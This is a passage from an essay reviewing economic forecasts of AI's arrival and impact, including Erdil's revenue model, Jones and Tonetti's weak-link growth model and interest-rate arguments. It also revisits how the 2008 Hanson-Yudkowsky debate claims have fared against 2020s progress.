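While Hanson turned to fertility and culture, other economists kept studying what AI would do in the next few decades. Some expect slow change, based on arguments Hanson seldom used, such as those from chip sales, bond prices and models in which a few hard-to-automate tasks limit growth across the economy. Most of their forecasts are about when AI will affect the economy, so someone could accept them and still expect human-level AI within ten years.

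### Twenty years to automate remote work

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, comes closest to predicting when the technology itself will arrive. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025), he gave a median estimate of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance of it within ten. Remote work covers most of the mental tasks people are paid for, but he measures its automation by revenue, so his forecast also depends on companies buying and using the AI.

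No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote jobs, so he looked for a financial trend instead. About 60% of US output goes to labour, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. He extended this figure to the whole world, adjusted it down because poorer countries have fewer such jobs, and arrived at $20 trillion. Then he asked when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would earn that much.

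If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, this would take seven or eight years. If the company instead kept adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, as it did between early 2023 and early 2025, it would take some 250 years. Erdil thought the actual time would be between these two figures. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. He therefore assumed that Nvidia's growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling of its revenue.

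He wrote that the exact figure of 30% doesn't matter because any slowdown would put the date decades away, but that isn't quite right. Suppose revenue needs seven more doublings and the first takes a year.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% (a straight line) | 127 years |

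These round numbers won't reproduce his curve exactly, but they show that a mild slowdown adds only a few years.

The $20 trillion figure also depends on AI costing as much as the workers it replaces. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, full automation would need only $2 trillion of revenue, which is fewer than four doublings away, or about six years even with the 30% slowdown. Nvidia's revenue is also what companies spend on chips, which could far exceed the value of the work they get from them.

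Erdil expected AI to be expensive because computers' speed advantage over people had been shrinking as they took on new kinds of work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the long research tasks that OpenAI's Deep Research performs. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI moved into work that evolution has made people good at. In early 2025 the AI industry earned roughly $10,000 a year per high-end chip, about the same as world output per person. Revenue per chip had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had become much more capable.

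He got a similar date from computing power. He estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which puts the total for all the world's brains at nearly 10²⁵. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024. If computing prices keep falling as they have, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined. But remote work doesn't occupy every brain all day. If a tenth of the population did it for a quarter of the hours in a week, the computing power needed would be 40 times lower, and supply would reach it more than five doublings sooner.

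People who forecast much earlier dates usually expect AI to automate AI research first and then improve so fast that it automates everything else. Erdil replied that a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote jobs, and that research needs experiments and data as well as thought. He also argued that many of the best software ideas only work at large scale, which fits what Gundlach and colleagues found about the transformer. He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

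He does expect explosive economic growth, but only after AI has automated much of the economy. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for US growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060, a decade or more after his median for remote work. By 2025 these forecasts made him a sceptic among AI researchers, although his date for remote work is about a century earlier than Hanson's 2150.

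### The weak-link model

Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist, is willing to assume that AI becomes extremely capable. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), he points out that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but an economist still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his observation that electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all left US growth at about 2% a year.

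He explains this with weak links, the tasks that machines can't yet do and that therefore limit total output. Suppose an office produces reports that each take three hours of calculation and one hour of judgement, so it finishes one every four hours. If AI makes the calculation instant and free, the office finishes one every hour, four times as many. Further improvements in calculation can't raise output. Haggstrom used the same arithmetic to work out how much an AI could speed up its own research.

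In a whole economy, people can partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. (Nordhaus's elasticity was between inputs such as information and labour.) If s is the share of GDP that now pays for a group of tasks, and AI makes those tasks unlimited and free, output is multiplied by

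(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

In the office, s is three-quarters and σ is one-half, so the exponent is 1 and output rises fourfold. When σ is 1 or more, the weak links no longer limit output, and it becomes infinite.

| σ | Software free (2% of GDP) | All cognitive work free (a third of GDP) | 95% of the economy free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | up 0.9% | up 19% | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | up 2% | up 50% | 20 times |
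| 0.75 | up 6% | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. The middle column assumes that half of all labour income pays for cognitive work. (The Conversable Economist summary calls this half of all economic inputs, but that would raise output by 35%.)

A gain of 19% from infinite amounts of thinking seems very small, partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed and does not move the people who used to do the thinking into other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the same production function would give a gain of about 48%, which is still bounded but two and a half times as large.

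Jones starts this calculation by assuming that AI can already do every cognitive task perfectly, so it can't be evidence that such AI is far away, and he doesn't claim it is. He published the article in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In 冷眸's Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), he writes that in ten years AI models may be able to do almost anything a capable person now does on a computer.

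### An explosion that takes decades

Jones and Tonetti also simulate machines taking over more tasks year by year. In the simulation, new ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more work, including research, and the extra output pays for more research. They also measure how much faster machines have improved at their tasks than people have at theirs. The difference was at least 3.6 percentage points a year in US business as a whole since 1950, and at least 9.5 in the computer industry since 1987.

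In a talk in May 2026, Jones said, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" If AI continues the pattern of US business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

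In the baseline case, machines keep taking over tasks but never quite finish, and the long-run growth rate of income per person is

g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ is the strength of the feedback from output to ideas and back. With population growth of 1% and the Φ of 0.95 that Jones and Tonetti calculate for US business, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, just short of the rate at which Nordhaus would declare a Singularity. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and a Φ of 0.99 would give 99%. Above 1, no steady rate exists and growth explodes. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to choose between these futures, and the simulation needs well over a century to get near 19%.

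The historical measurements are uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task, a step they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum difference between machines and people in US business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The results have also changed between versions. In January 2026 they put the income gain by 2060 at 19%, and by May the fast scenario had growth of 13% in 2040.

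Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), thinks even 13% is too slow and expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, would change three things in the model. New ideas in the model improve every task in the same general way, but companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at whichever task is holding them back. The model also treats all ideas alike, so AI can't improve AI faster than it improves tractors. Finally, it leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population.

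The first two points are good. If people work hardest on the weakest link, it won't stay weak for as long as past averages suggest. The point about digital workers changes less than it seems to, since in the model machines can already replace people completely at any task they can do cheaply enough. More copies of an AI help with a weak link only if the AI can do that task. So the question is still how soon AI will be able to do the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest some that might need people for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building, calming a patient with dementia at night and negotiating a delicate business deal.

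Most of these tasks need a body or another person's trust. A human-level AI could do nearly all mental work and still leave them to people, so growth might stay modest for years after it arrived. In the slow scenario, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3%, and past data don't show which will happen.

The benefits of AI may come slowly, but Jones warns that weak links could make its dangers arrive sooner. Someone who uses AI to break one essential link, such as the financial system, can do great harm long before AI has made anyone much richer.

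### Interest rates as a forecast

Some economists look for a forecast of AI in bond prices, because investors who lend money for 30 years have to think about what the world will be like by then. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued, first in a forum post and then in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that long-term real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) would already be high if investors expected AI to transform the world within a few decades.

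People who expect to be much richer later would like to spend some of that money now, so they save less and borrow more. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to find a lender. In a simple textbook version,

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

where θ measures how much people dislike having their spending vary from year to year. With impatience at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 10%, it would be 11%. An extinction risk of 2% a year would add another two points.

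When Chow and colleagues wrote the post, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. The method is attractive because an investor who thinks markets are wrong can bet on higher rates and will make money as soon as other investors agree, without waiting for the AI.

But the method works much better for people who are sure than for those who aren't. Suppose growth stays at 2% for 15 years and may then jump to 10% for the next 15. With the same textbook numbers, the real rate on a 30-year loan depends on the chance of that jump.

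| Chance of the jump | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| Certain | 7.0% |

If the boom comes, the lender will be rich anyway and will hardly need the repayment. Lenders therefore care most about being repaid if it doesn't come, so the rate stays close to normal. A one-in-five chance of the largest boom in history adds half a percentage point to the rate, which would be easy to miss among other influences on interest rates, such as government deficits, ageing populations and central banks. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a boom, but much weaker evidence that they have ruled one out.

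*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog of Hanson's colleagues Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, raises another difficulty, which is that economic growth brings new goods as well as more of the existing ones. The textbook formula treats growth only as more of the same, such as a tenth television, which is worth little to anyone. If AI led to a treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might want to save now to afford it later, which would push rates down.

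Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found a reason for rates to rise further. He assumes that AI will take over labour and that each household will control a share of the AI in proportion to its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to be rich by then. In his main scenarios, this competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. If he is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect such AI soon. But his result depends on households believing that control of AI will be divided this way, and few people outside economics have probably thought about it.

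Interest rates can reflect only what investors expect about growth or extinction, which is a serious limitation under the weak-link model. In the model's slow scenario, growth is only half a percentage point higher by 2075, so even investors who knew the future perfectly would barely change what they charged for a loan. AI could match people at nearly all mental work in 2035 without any warning in bond prices. A rise in rates wouldn't prove that investors had changed their minds about AI's future either, since companies that borrow heavily to build data centres also push rates up.

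### Economists who expect faster change

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the organisers as the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham of METR. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories warn that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time.

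The signatories include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, though Silicon Canals notes that AI company staff signed for themselves, not their employers. They don't ask anyone to slow AI down, as IBTimes UK's *AI May Give Us Only a Few Years* points out. They call for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people, as quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

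The number of signatures shows that leading economists now take very fast change seriously, which few did when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated, but not that they expect it. The statement's forecasts all use "may" or "could", so someone who put the chance at 10% could honestly sign. An economist can also expect little from AI in the next ten years and still want governments to prepare in case that forecast is wrong. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, signed even though in 2024 he had estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, according to Jones and Tonetti. They also cite a reply by Aghion and Bunel that put the figure at 0.7.

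Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, goes further than the statement he helped to organise. In the accompanying release, he said that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, but that "AI may give us only a few years". Summarising his latest paper in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole 2026), a profile by his university, he says that if AI research becomes fully automated, a growth explosion could follow "within as little as three years".

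Like Yudkowsky's four-year series, this claim is about takeoff, not arrival. It conflicts with Jones and Tonetti's simulations, in which growth takes about 40 years to explode even in the fast scenario. Jones and Tonetti assume that research is automated along with the rest of the economy, at the pace of the computer industry, while Korinek starts from the point at which AI does all of its own research. Someone who believes that AI research will be among the first jobs to be automated has good reason to prefer Korinek's starting point, but the need for experiments and chips, which worries Erdil, could still make takeoff last much longer than three years.

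Korinek accepts the economic data that make other economists cautious. He told Cole that from a macroeconomic perspective "you can't really see AI anywhere yet". He is more impressed by investment in AI, which has grown two and a half times over in each of the past two years. He finds that investment hard to justify if AI were to stay as it was a year ago, though the companies investing could be wrong.

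Both Jones and Korinek now work for Anthropic, which sells AI and has an interest in people believing that AI matters. Korinek is on leave from Virginia and leads the company's research on transformative AI. According to the note printed with 冷眸's translation, Jones took leave from Stanford to become a paid employee on 30 June 2026. Anthropic first approached him when his article was already in proof. Jones expects AI's gains to take decades and Korinek thinks they could take a few years, a disagreement that their shared employer can't explain.

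A survey suggests that economists in general are divided in the same way. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts and the general public for forecasts. The experts' disagreements came more from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different views about how fast AI will progress. The experts strongly favoured targeted government policies such as retraining workers. The public supported those too, along with a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

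## How the 2008 claims about building AI have fared

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how people would build human-level AI, a question that growth models barely address. They disagreed, for example, about whether people would have to enter an AI's knowledge by hand and how much computing power it would need. Anyone can now check several of these smaller claims, though nobody has seen a FOOM or an economy of ems.

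### A scorecard from 2023

In 2023 a member of the online forum LessWrong scored the debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, using only MIRI's book of the debate as a source. Choosing one document in advance makes it harder to cherry-pick someone's best or worst predictions, though the reviewer admits to skimming the parts that seemed irrelevant.

For each claim, the reviewer asks whether events would have surprised Hanson's supporters more than Yudkowsky's. Statisticians compare theories in a similar way. If Yudkowsky's supporters had given an outcome an 80% chance and Hanson's had given it 20%, the outcome would favour Yudkowsky by four to one. But the two men seldom gave probabilities, so the reviewer has to guess how surprised each side would have been.

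| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it promising to enter knowledge by hand? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or ems come first? | AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AIs easily share what they learn? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements spread between projects? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| How much does computing power matter? | Far less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson |
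| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | A good design can skip much of it | Yes | None |

The reviewer concludes that Hanson did slightly better than Yudkowsky, by three questions to two. Hanson's two wins on sharing both came about because most researchers now use similar neural networks, and if they count as one, the score is two each. Whether building AI takes a few big insights or many small ones also got no clear verdict, because that depends on how one reads the two men.

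### Entering knowledge by hand

Cyc is a database of facts that people enter in a form a computer can reason with. To record that Bob is an engineer, someone links the entry for Bob to the entry for engineers with a relation called "works-as". A program then uses these facts in long chains of deduction. Cyc's creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from an earlier program that AIs learned slowly because they contained so little knowledge.

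Hanson found Cyc's approach reasonable. He admired the size of its database and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc understood almost nothing, and proposed testing a program by replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc's "engineer" would become a meaningless label with a few links to other labels. A language model passes a version of this test, since it receives text as arbitrary numbers and has to learn from the patterns among them.

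As the commenter Zack_M_Davis points out, Hanson also expected AIs that could use Cyc to be feasible well before AIs that could use random human writings. The reverse happened. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Few people would say language models have reached human level, so they haven't fully refuted that claim, but they have got much further by this route than he expected.

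Cyc still had customers in 2023, and its makers advertise that people can audit its reasoning, which is hard to do with a neural network. One commenter on the review argued that hand-written reasoning is slow but is the only real path to human-level AI, and that language models are impressive toys that return an average of what they have read and cannot reason. That is harder to argue now than it was in 2023, because reasoning models have since learned to solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. These models may still stop short of human level, but that would not show that Cyc could get further.

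Hanson was right about part of Lenat's lesson, since knowing a great deal has proved very useful, but he was wrong about how an AI would acquire that knowledge. Lenat began Cyc in 1984, and by 2023 his company claimed 25 million statements, or about 640,000 a year. If human-level AI needed a billion statements, a number invented for illustration, people would need another 1,500 years to enter the rest at that pace. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion words and word fragments in a single run. A word is not equivalent to a Cyc statement, but the comparison shows why someone who expected people to enter the knowledge might expect human-level AI to take centuries.

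### Sharing between AIs

A single AI is more likely to pull far ahead of the rest if the others can't easily use what it has learned.

Yudkowsky expected AIs to have trouble sharing what they learned. Every AI project he saw in 2008 had its own design, and nobody could buy a package of learned knowledge and plug it in. He thought even two AIs with the same design might struggle. If each formed its own concept of an apple on first seeing one, then built further ideas on that concept, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that most technologies start out in many different forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge on a few. He expected AI designs to converge too, which would make sharing easier.

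AI designs did converge, largely on the transformer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also gives examples of people reusing what a network has learned. They can adapt a network that recognises photographs to other visual tasks, and merge two versions of the same image generator by averaging their parameters.

Several commenters thought this item should have been scored in Yudkowsky's favour. Averaging two networks' parameters works only if the networks start with the same parameters and share the early part of their training. If one network uses its first unit to detect edges and its second to detect colour, and another network does the reverse, averaging their parameters produces two units that each partly detect both and do neither well. Commenters also pointed out that companies usually trained new language models from scratch, which would be odd if learned content were easy to move.

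Other commenters answered that some methods work better than averaging. Researchers have joined an image network to a language model by training only a small link between them. They can also use distillation, in which one model trains on another's answers. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it used distillation to train smaller models from Meta and Alibaba to reason like R1.

Yudkowsky was right that separately trained networks store knowledge in incompatible ways, but much of that knowledge can still be transferred through text, just as people with different brains can learn from the same book. Hanson's argument requires only that rivals have some fairly cheap way to catch up, and distillation is one. The item still favours him, though less clearly than the reviewer thought.

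Yudkowsky expected design improvements to stay within the AI that made them for a similar reason. He thought an AI could change its own source code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. By 2011 he had accepted that chess programs borrowed techniques from one another, but he kept his general view. The reviewer calls him clearly wrong, because a better transformer would help with speech, text and images. Reasoning models are a newer example of techniques spreading, since DeepSeek published a way to train a model comparable to o1 within months of o1's release.

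One commenter objected that the reviewer had misunderstood the claim. In a neural network, the counterpart of source code may be the parameters, and a change that improves one network's parameters is nearly useless to another network. On that reading, Yudkowsky was right. The past 18 years also have not tested the case he cared about most, an AI that improves itself in secret and might share nothing. People directed the improvements that have spread so far, and people publish papers, change jobs and copy their competitors.

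### Computing power against architecture

Yudkowsky estimated in 2008 that an AI about as smart as a person could probably run on a desktop computer of the time, and maybe on one from 1996. He expected a small team with a deep insight to build the first such AI in a basement.

Hanson wrote less about hardware, but in 2011 he remarked that AI succeeds when cheap hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously, and this describes the following years well. The deep-learning boom is usually dated to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. It relied on existing techniques, but its makers ran them on graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network in about a week.

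According to one comment on the review, better algorithms reduced the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2020. Over the same period, the computing used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computing accounts for about 70% of the combined gain. For language models, its share is about 62% by Ho and colleagues' estimates. These shares are approximate because the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

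Another commenter argued that researchers' time and ideas had been scarcer than computers. In the commenter's view, people in 2008 who were given the recipe for a small modern language model could have built a machine to train it and had it working within a year, while researchers given only today's computers would have needed many years to work out what to do with them.

The first half of this is surprisingly plausible. The commenter suggested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and learned from about 400 billion words and word fragments. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each fragment, so the total is

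6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations

The fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would have needed 167 days at full speed to train GPT-J, and probably more than a year in practice. That machine cost about $100 million. A desktop with one of the best graphics cards of 2008 could manage about 10¹² operations a second and would have needed over 450 years. GPT-J is also far below human level. The example supports Yudkowsky's view that people in 2008 lacked important ideas, but it makes his scenario of a team building AI in a basement look very unlikely.

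He could reply that his estimate was for running a mind, which takes far less computing than training one. A commenter defended him on this point, noting that people could already run language models on a laptop. Another answered that those models were much weaker than the best ones, and that a mind also has to learn. Small models have since improved greatly, and some that run on a good laptop now beat the original GPT-4 on many tests. But such a laptop is much more powerful than a 2008 desktop, and training the model still required a data centre.

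Yudkowsky has also suggested that AI needed so much computing because of researchers' cognitive limitations rather than any basic fact about computer science. Even if he is right, the researchers who build human-level AI will probably have similar limitations, so forecasters should still expect them to need a lot of computing.

### Accumulated human knowledge

Hanson thought that humans owe most of their power to what earlier generations worked out. He said in 2011 that if a group of people were given slightly better brains and left in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them. Yudkowsky emphasised the better brain, pointing out that humans overtook other animals even though those animals had been around for millions of years longer.

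In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his view, because discarding centuries of human expertise had made the program play better. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without such knowledge. Go has simple rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result from each game, but very little human knowledge comes from areas like that.

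Language models seemed to support Hanson's view, since their makers train them on a large share of everything people have written. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* mentions that the paper on the language model PaLM 2 credits more people with work on the data (18) than on the architecture. Even so, the reviewer declined to name a winner. A commenter warned that imitation has a limit, because a perfect imitator of chimpanzees would be no more capable than a chimpanzee. Others replied that predicting text well requires a model of the people and events that produced it, and that further training might bring out abilities that ordinary imitation leaves hidden.

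Reasoning models combine the two approaches. They start from human text, as Hanson would expect, and then improve through practice, as AlphaGo Zero did. Yudkowsky's position would become much stronger if AI could learn to run a company or treat patients through practice too. For now, the most general systems still start from human writing, which is closer to Hanson's view.

### How Yudkowsky and Garfinkel judged the debate

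In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel judged that Hanson's emphasis on computing power and "content" (data and knowledge) fitted the previous decade better than Yudkowsky's emphasis on a few insights.

He also found Yudkowsky's reasons weak. One was that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte, which suggests that the design of a mind is fairly short. Garfinkel accepted that a short program might be enough, but pointed out that computing power could still be the main obstacle. Large models illustrate this. PaLM's 540 billion parameters fill about a thousand gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much as a genome. A far shorter program produced them by running for a long time on many processors.

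In his post, Garfinkel acknowledges that he chose predictions that had gone badly for Yudkowsky because he wanted to discourage people from relying too much on Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. He also thought there was a roughly 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the post. In the notes, he calls Cyc a clear dead end and says that Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some other points.

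Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same decade. He claims that he was closer to right than Hanson, and that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. In the debate, he had expected that an AI would need a fairly complicated design to become generally capable. Instead, simple networks learned many kinds of task and kept improving as people gave them more computing power. By his account, deep learning went further, and sooner, than he had argued.

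Yudkowsky has a good case on generality. Hanson expected AI to need many specialised parts, but one language model can now do a wide range of work. Yudkowsky argued in the debate that it would be hard to build an AI that matched people at a job such as biology research but could not learn many other jobs. He later said he had also argued that a general design would not need a special part for each task, as humans have no "Car Design Cortex", but the reviewer searched the book and could not find that argument. Yudkowsky seems to have predicted general ability more clearly than he predicted simple designs.

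An error in this direction doesn't support Hanson's late dates, but it does weaken the case for FOOM. Yudkowsky now says he can imagine people scaling up a system to human level or somewhat beyond without any self-improvement. He also finds it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

Critics of his claim replied that the debate was too open to interpretation to count as a forecasting record. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that they name measurable trends and bet on them. Yudkowsky answered that people can always find a smooth trend in hindsight, but that doesn't mean they could have predicted it. He is right about hindsight, but the same problem affects his own claim of victory as much as Hanson's.

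### The date and the takeoff

A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judged that events had favoured Yudkowsky on early arrival and very general designs, and Hanson on the importance of computing, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Most of Hanson's successes concern takeoff, while his clearest failure bears on when human-level AI will arrive.

| What happened | Effect on the arrival date | Effect on takeoff |
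|---|---|---|
| AI learned from text instead of hand-entered facts | Much earlier | Little |
| Models can learn from one another's output | Somewhat earlier | Harder for one AI to stay ahead |
| Improvements in design spread | Earlier | Harder for one AI to stay ahead |
| AI needed a great deal of computing | Depends on how fast people can supply it | Probably slower and easier to notice |
| Human knowledge mattered, but much of it was in writing | Earlier than if people had to enter it | Slower where AI must learn from the physical world |

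A need for computing power doesn't imply that human-level AI will arrive late, and neither do shared designs. Hanson could be right that AI needs a great deal of computing and still be wrong by decades about the date, because companies increased their spending on computing so quickly.

Sharing discoveries can bring human-level AI sooner. If five companies each find different improvements worth 20% a year and keep them secret, each company takes about 38 years to become a thousand times as efficient. If they share everything, they all improve by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, every year and get there in under eight years. As Hanson expected, none of them pulls ahead, but they all arrive about 30 years sooner. If some of the discoveries overlapped, sharing would take longer than this, but it would be slower than secrecy only if it discouraged the companies from doing the research.

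## How the dates have fared against AI in the 2020s

Hanson based his forecast of two to four centuries to human-level AI on a rate of progress. People can check that rate long before anyone could refute the forecast by building human-level AI. If researchers were covering 5% of the distance every 20 years, AI in 2026 should be only a little closer to human level than it was in 2012.

### What the survey answers implied for 2026

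In 2013 Claire Cardie told Hanson that natural language processing had covered 20% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, or 1% a year. At that rate, the field would reach 33% by 2026 and 100% in 2093. The same calculation works for the other answers.

| Researcher | Subfield | Answer | Human level at a constant rate | Distance covered by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardie | Language | 20% in 2013 | 2093 | 33% |
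| Henry Kautz | Language | 10% in 2016 | 2196 | 15% |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% in 2012 | 2392 | 8.5% |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% in 2013 | After 3993 | Under 1.7% |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% in 2014 | After 3994 | Under 1.6% |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% in 2017 | After 5997 | Under 0.8% |

The researchers did not forecast these dates themselves, and Kautz and Dollar, who both saw progress speeding up, would probably have rejected theirs.

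The measure is too vague to tell whether language stands at 33% or 40%. But the extrapolation implies only 3.5 percentage points of progress in analogical reasoning over 14 years, and people should be able to notice if the true figure were ten times as large.

### Language and Caplan's exams

Peter Norvig told Hanson in 2014 that computers still had a long way to go on "deeper question answering". Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, unintentionally ran a good test of this when he gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm, on which it got a D.

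Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, argued that new technologies fall far short of what was promised at least 95% of the time, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. He bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, that by 30 January 2029 no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each. Barnett chooses the AI, and he paid the $500 stake in advance.

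GPT-4 came out within three months. It scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, the fourth-highest mark in the class, and 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam has a 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As in six is 11%, so on his old view he had about a 90% chance of winning his bet. He now put that chance at 10 to 15% and thought he could win only by luck. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote, though he did not concede.

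GPT-4 did best on questions about what someone had argued. It got full marks on two questions about the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg, but only three out of ten for working out how the introduction of government licensing affects mechanics' wages. Caplan may have made this worse by asking for "true" or "false" before the explanation. One of his readers pointed out that a model has to work out its answer in the text it generates, so the reasons should come first.

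Friends assured Caplan that the first exam was not in GPT-4's training data, and he also tested it on a newer one. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett had marked the first exam himself and also given it an A, but he was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet. GPT-4's successors are much stronger and the deadline is in 2029, so Caplan will very probably lose.

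He mistakenly relied on the base rate after it had stopped being informative. Another reader observed that a forecaster who says no to every new technology may be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters. In *AI is improving faster than most humans realize*, published in the same month as the bet, Cowen (2023) mentioned the same D but drew nearly the opposite lesson. He pointed out that an early model from Anthropic had passed a blind-graded graduate exam in law and economics, and he warned that language models "can make leaps", though he did not expect mass unemployment.

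Exams are a narrow test of language, and people who do well on them don't always do well at work. OpenAI's GDPval is broader, with computer-based tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years of experience. Wiblin reports that in September 2025 the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, judges preferred the human answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. People judged the first test, but AI systems judged the later ones and may favor answers from other AI systems. Less than a year earlier, though, AI judges had preferred the human answers, so some of the improvement must be real.

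GDPval's tasks are well defined and much smaller than a job. Even so, it is very hard to believe that language has covered only 15% of the distance, as an extrapolation from Kautz's answer implies. Cardie's 33% also looks too low, though less obviously.

### Analogical reasoning

Analogical reasoning is a fairer test of the survey, because Mitchell still measures it and is sceptical of high scores. One traditional kind of problem uses strings of letters. If "abc" changes to "abd", what should "xyz" change to? No letter follows z, so a solver might instead move the first letter back by one and answer "wyz". In 2023 one team found that GPT-3 matched people on such problems. Mitchell and others then found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on variations that didn't affect people's performance.

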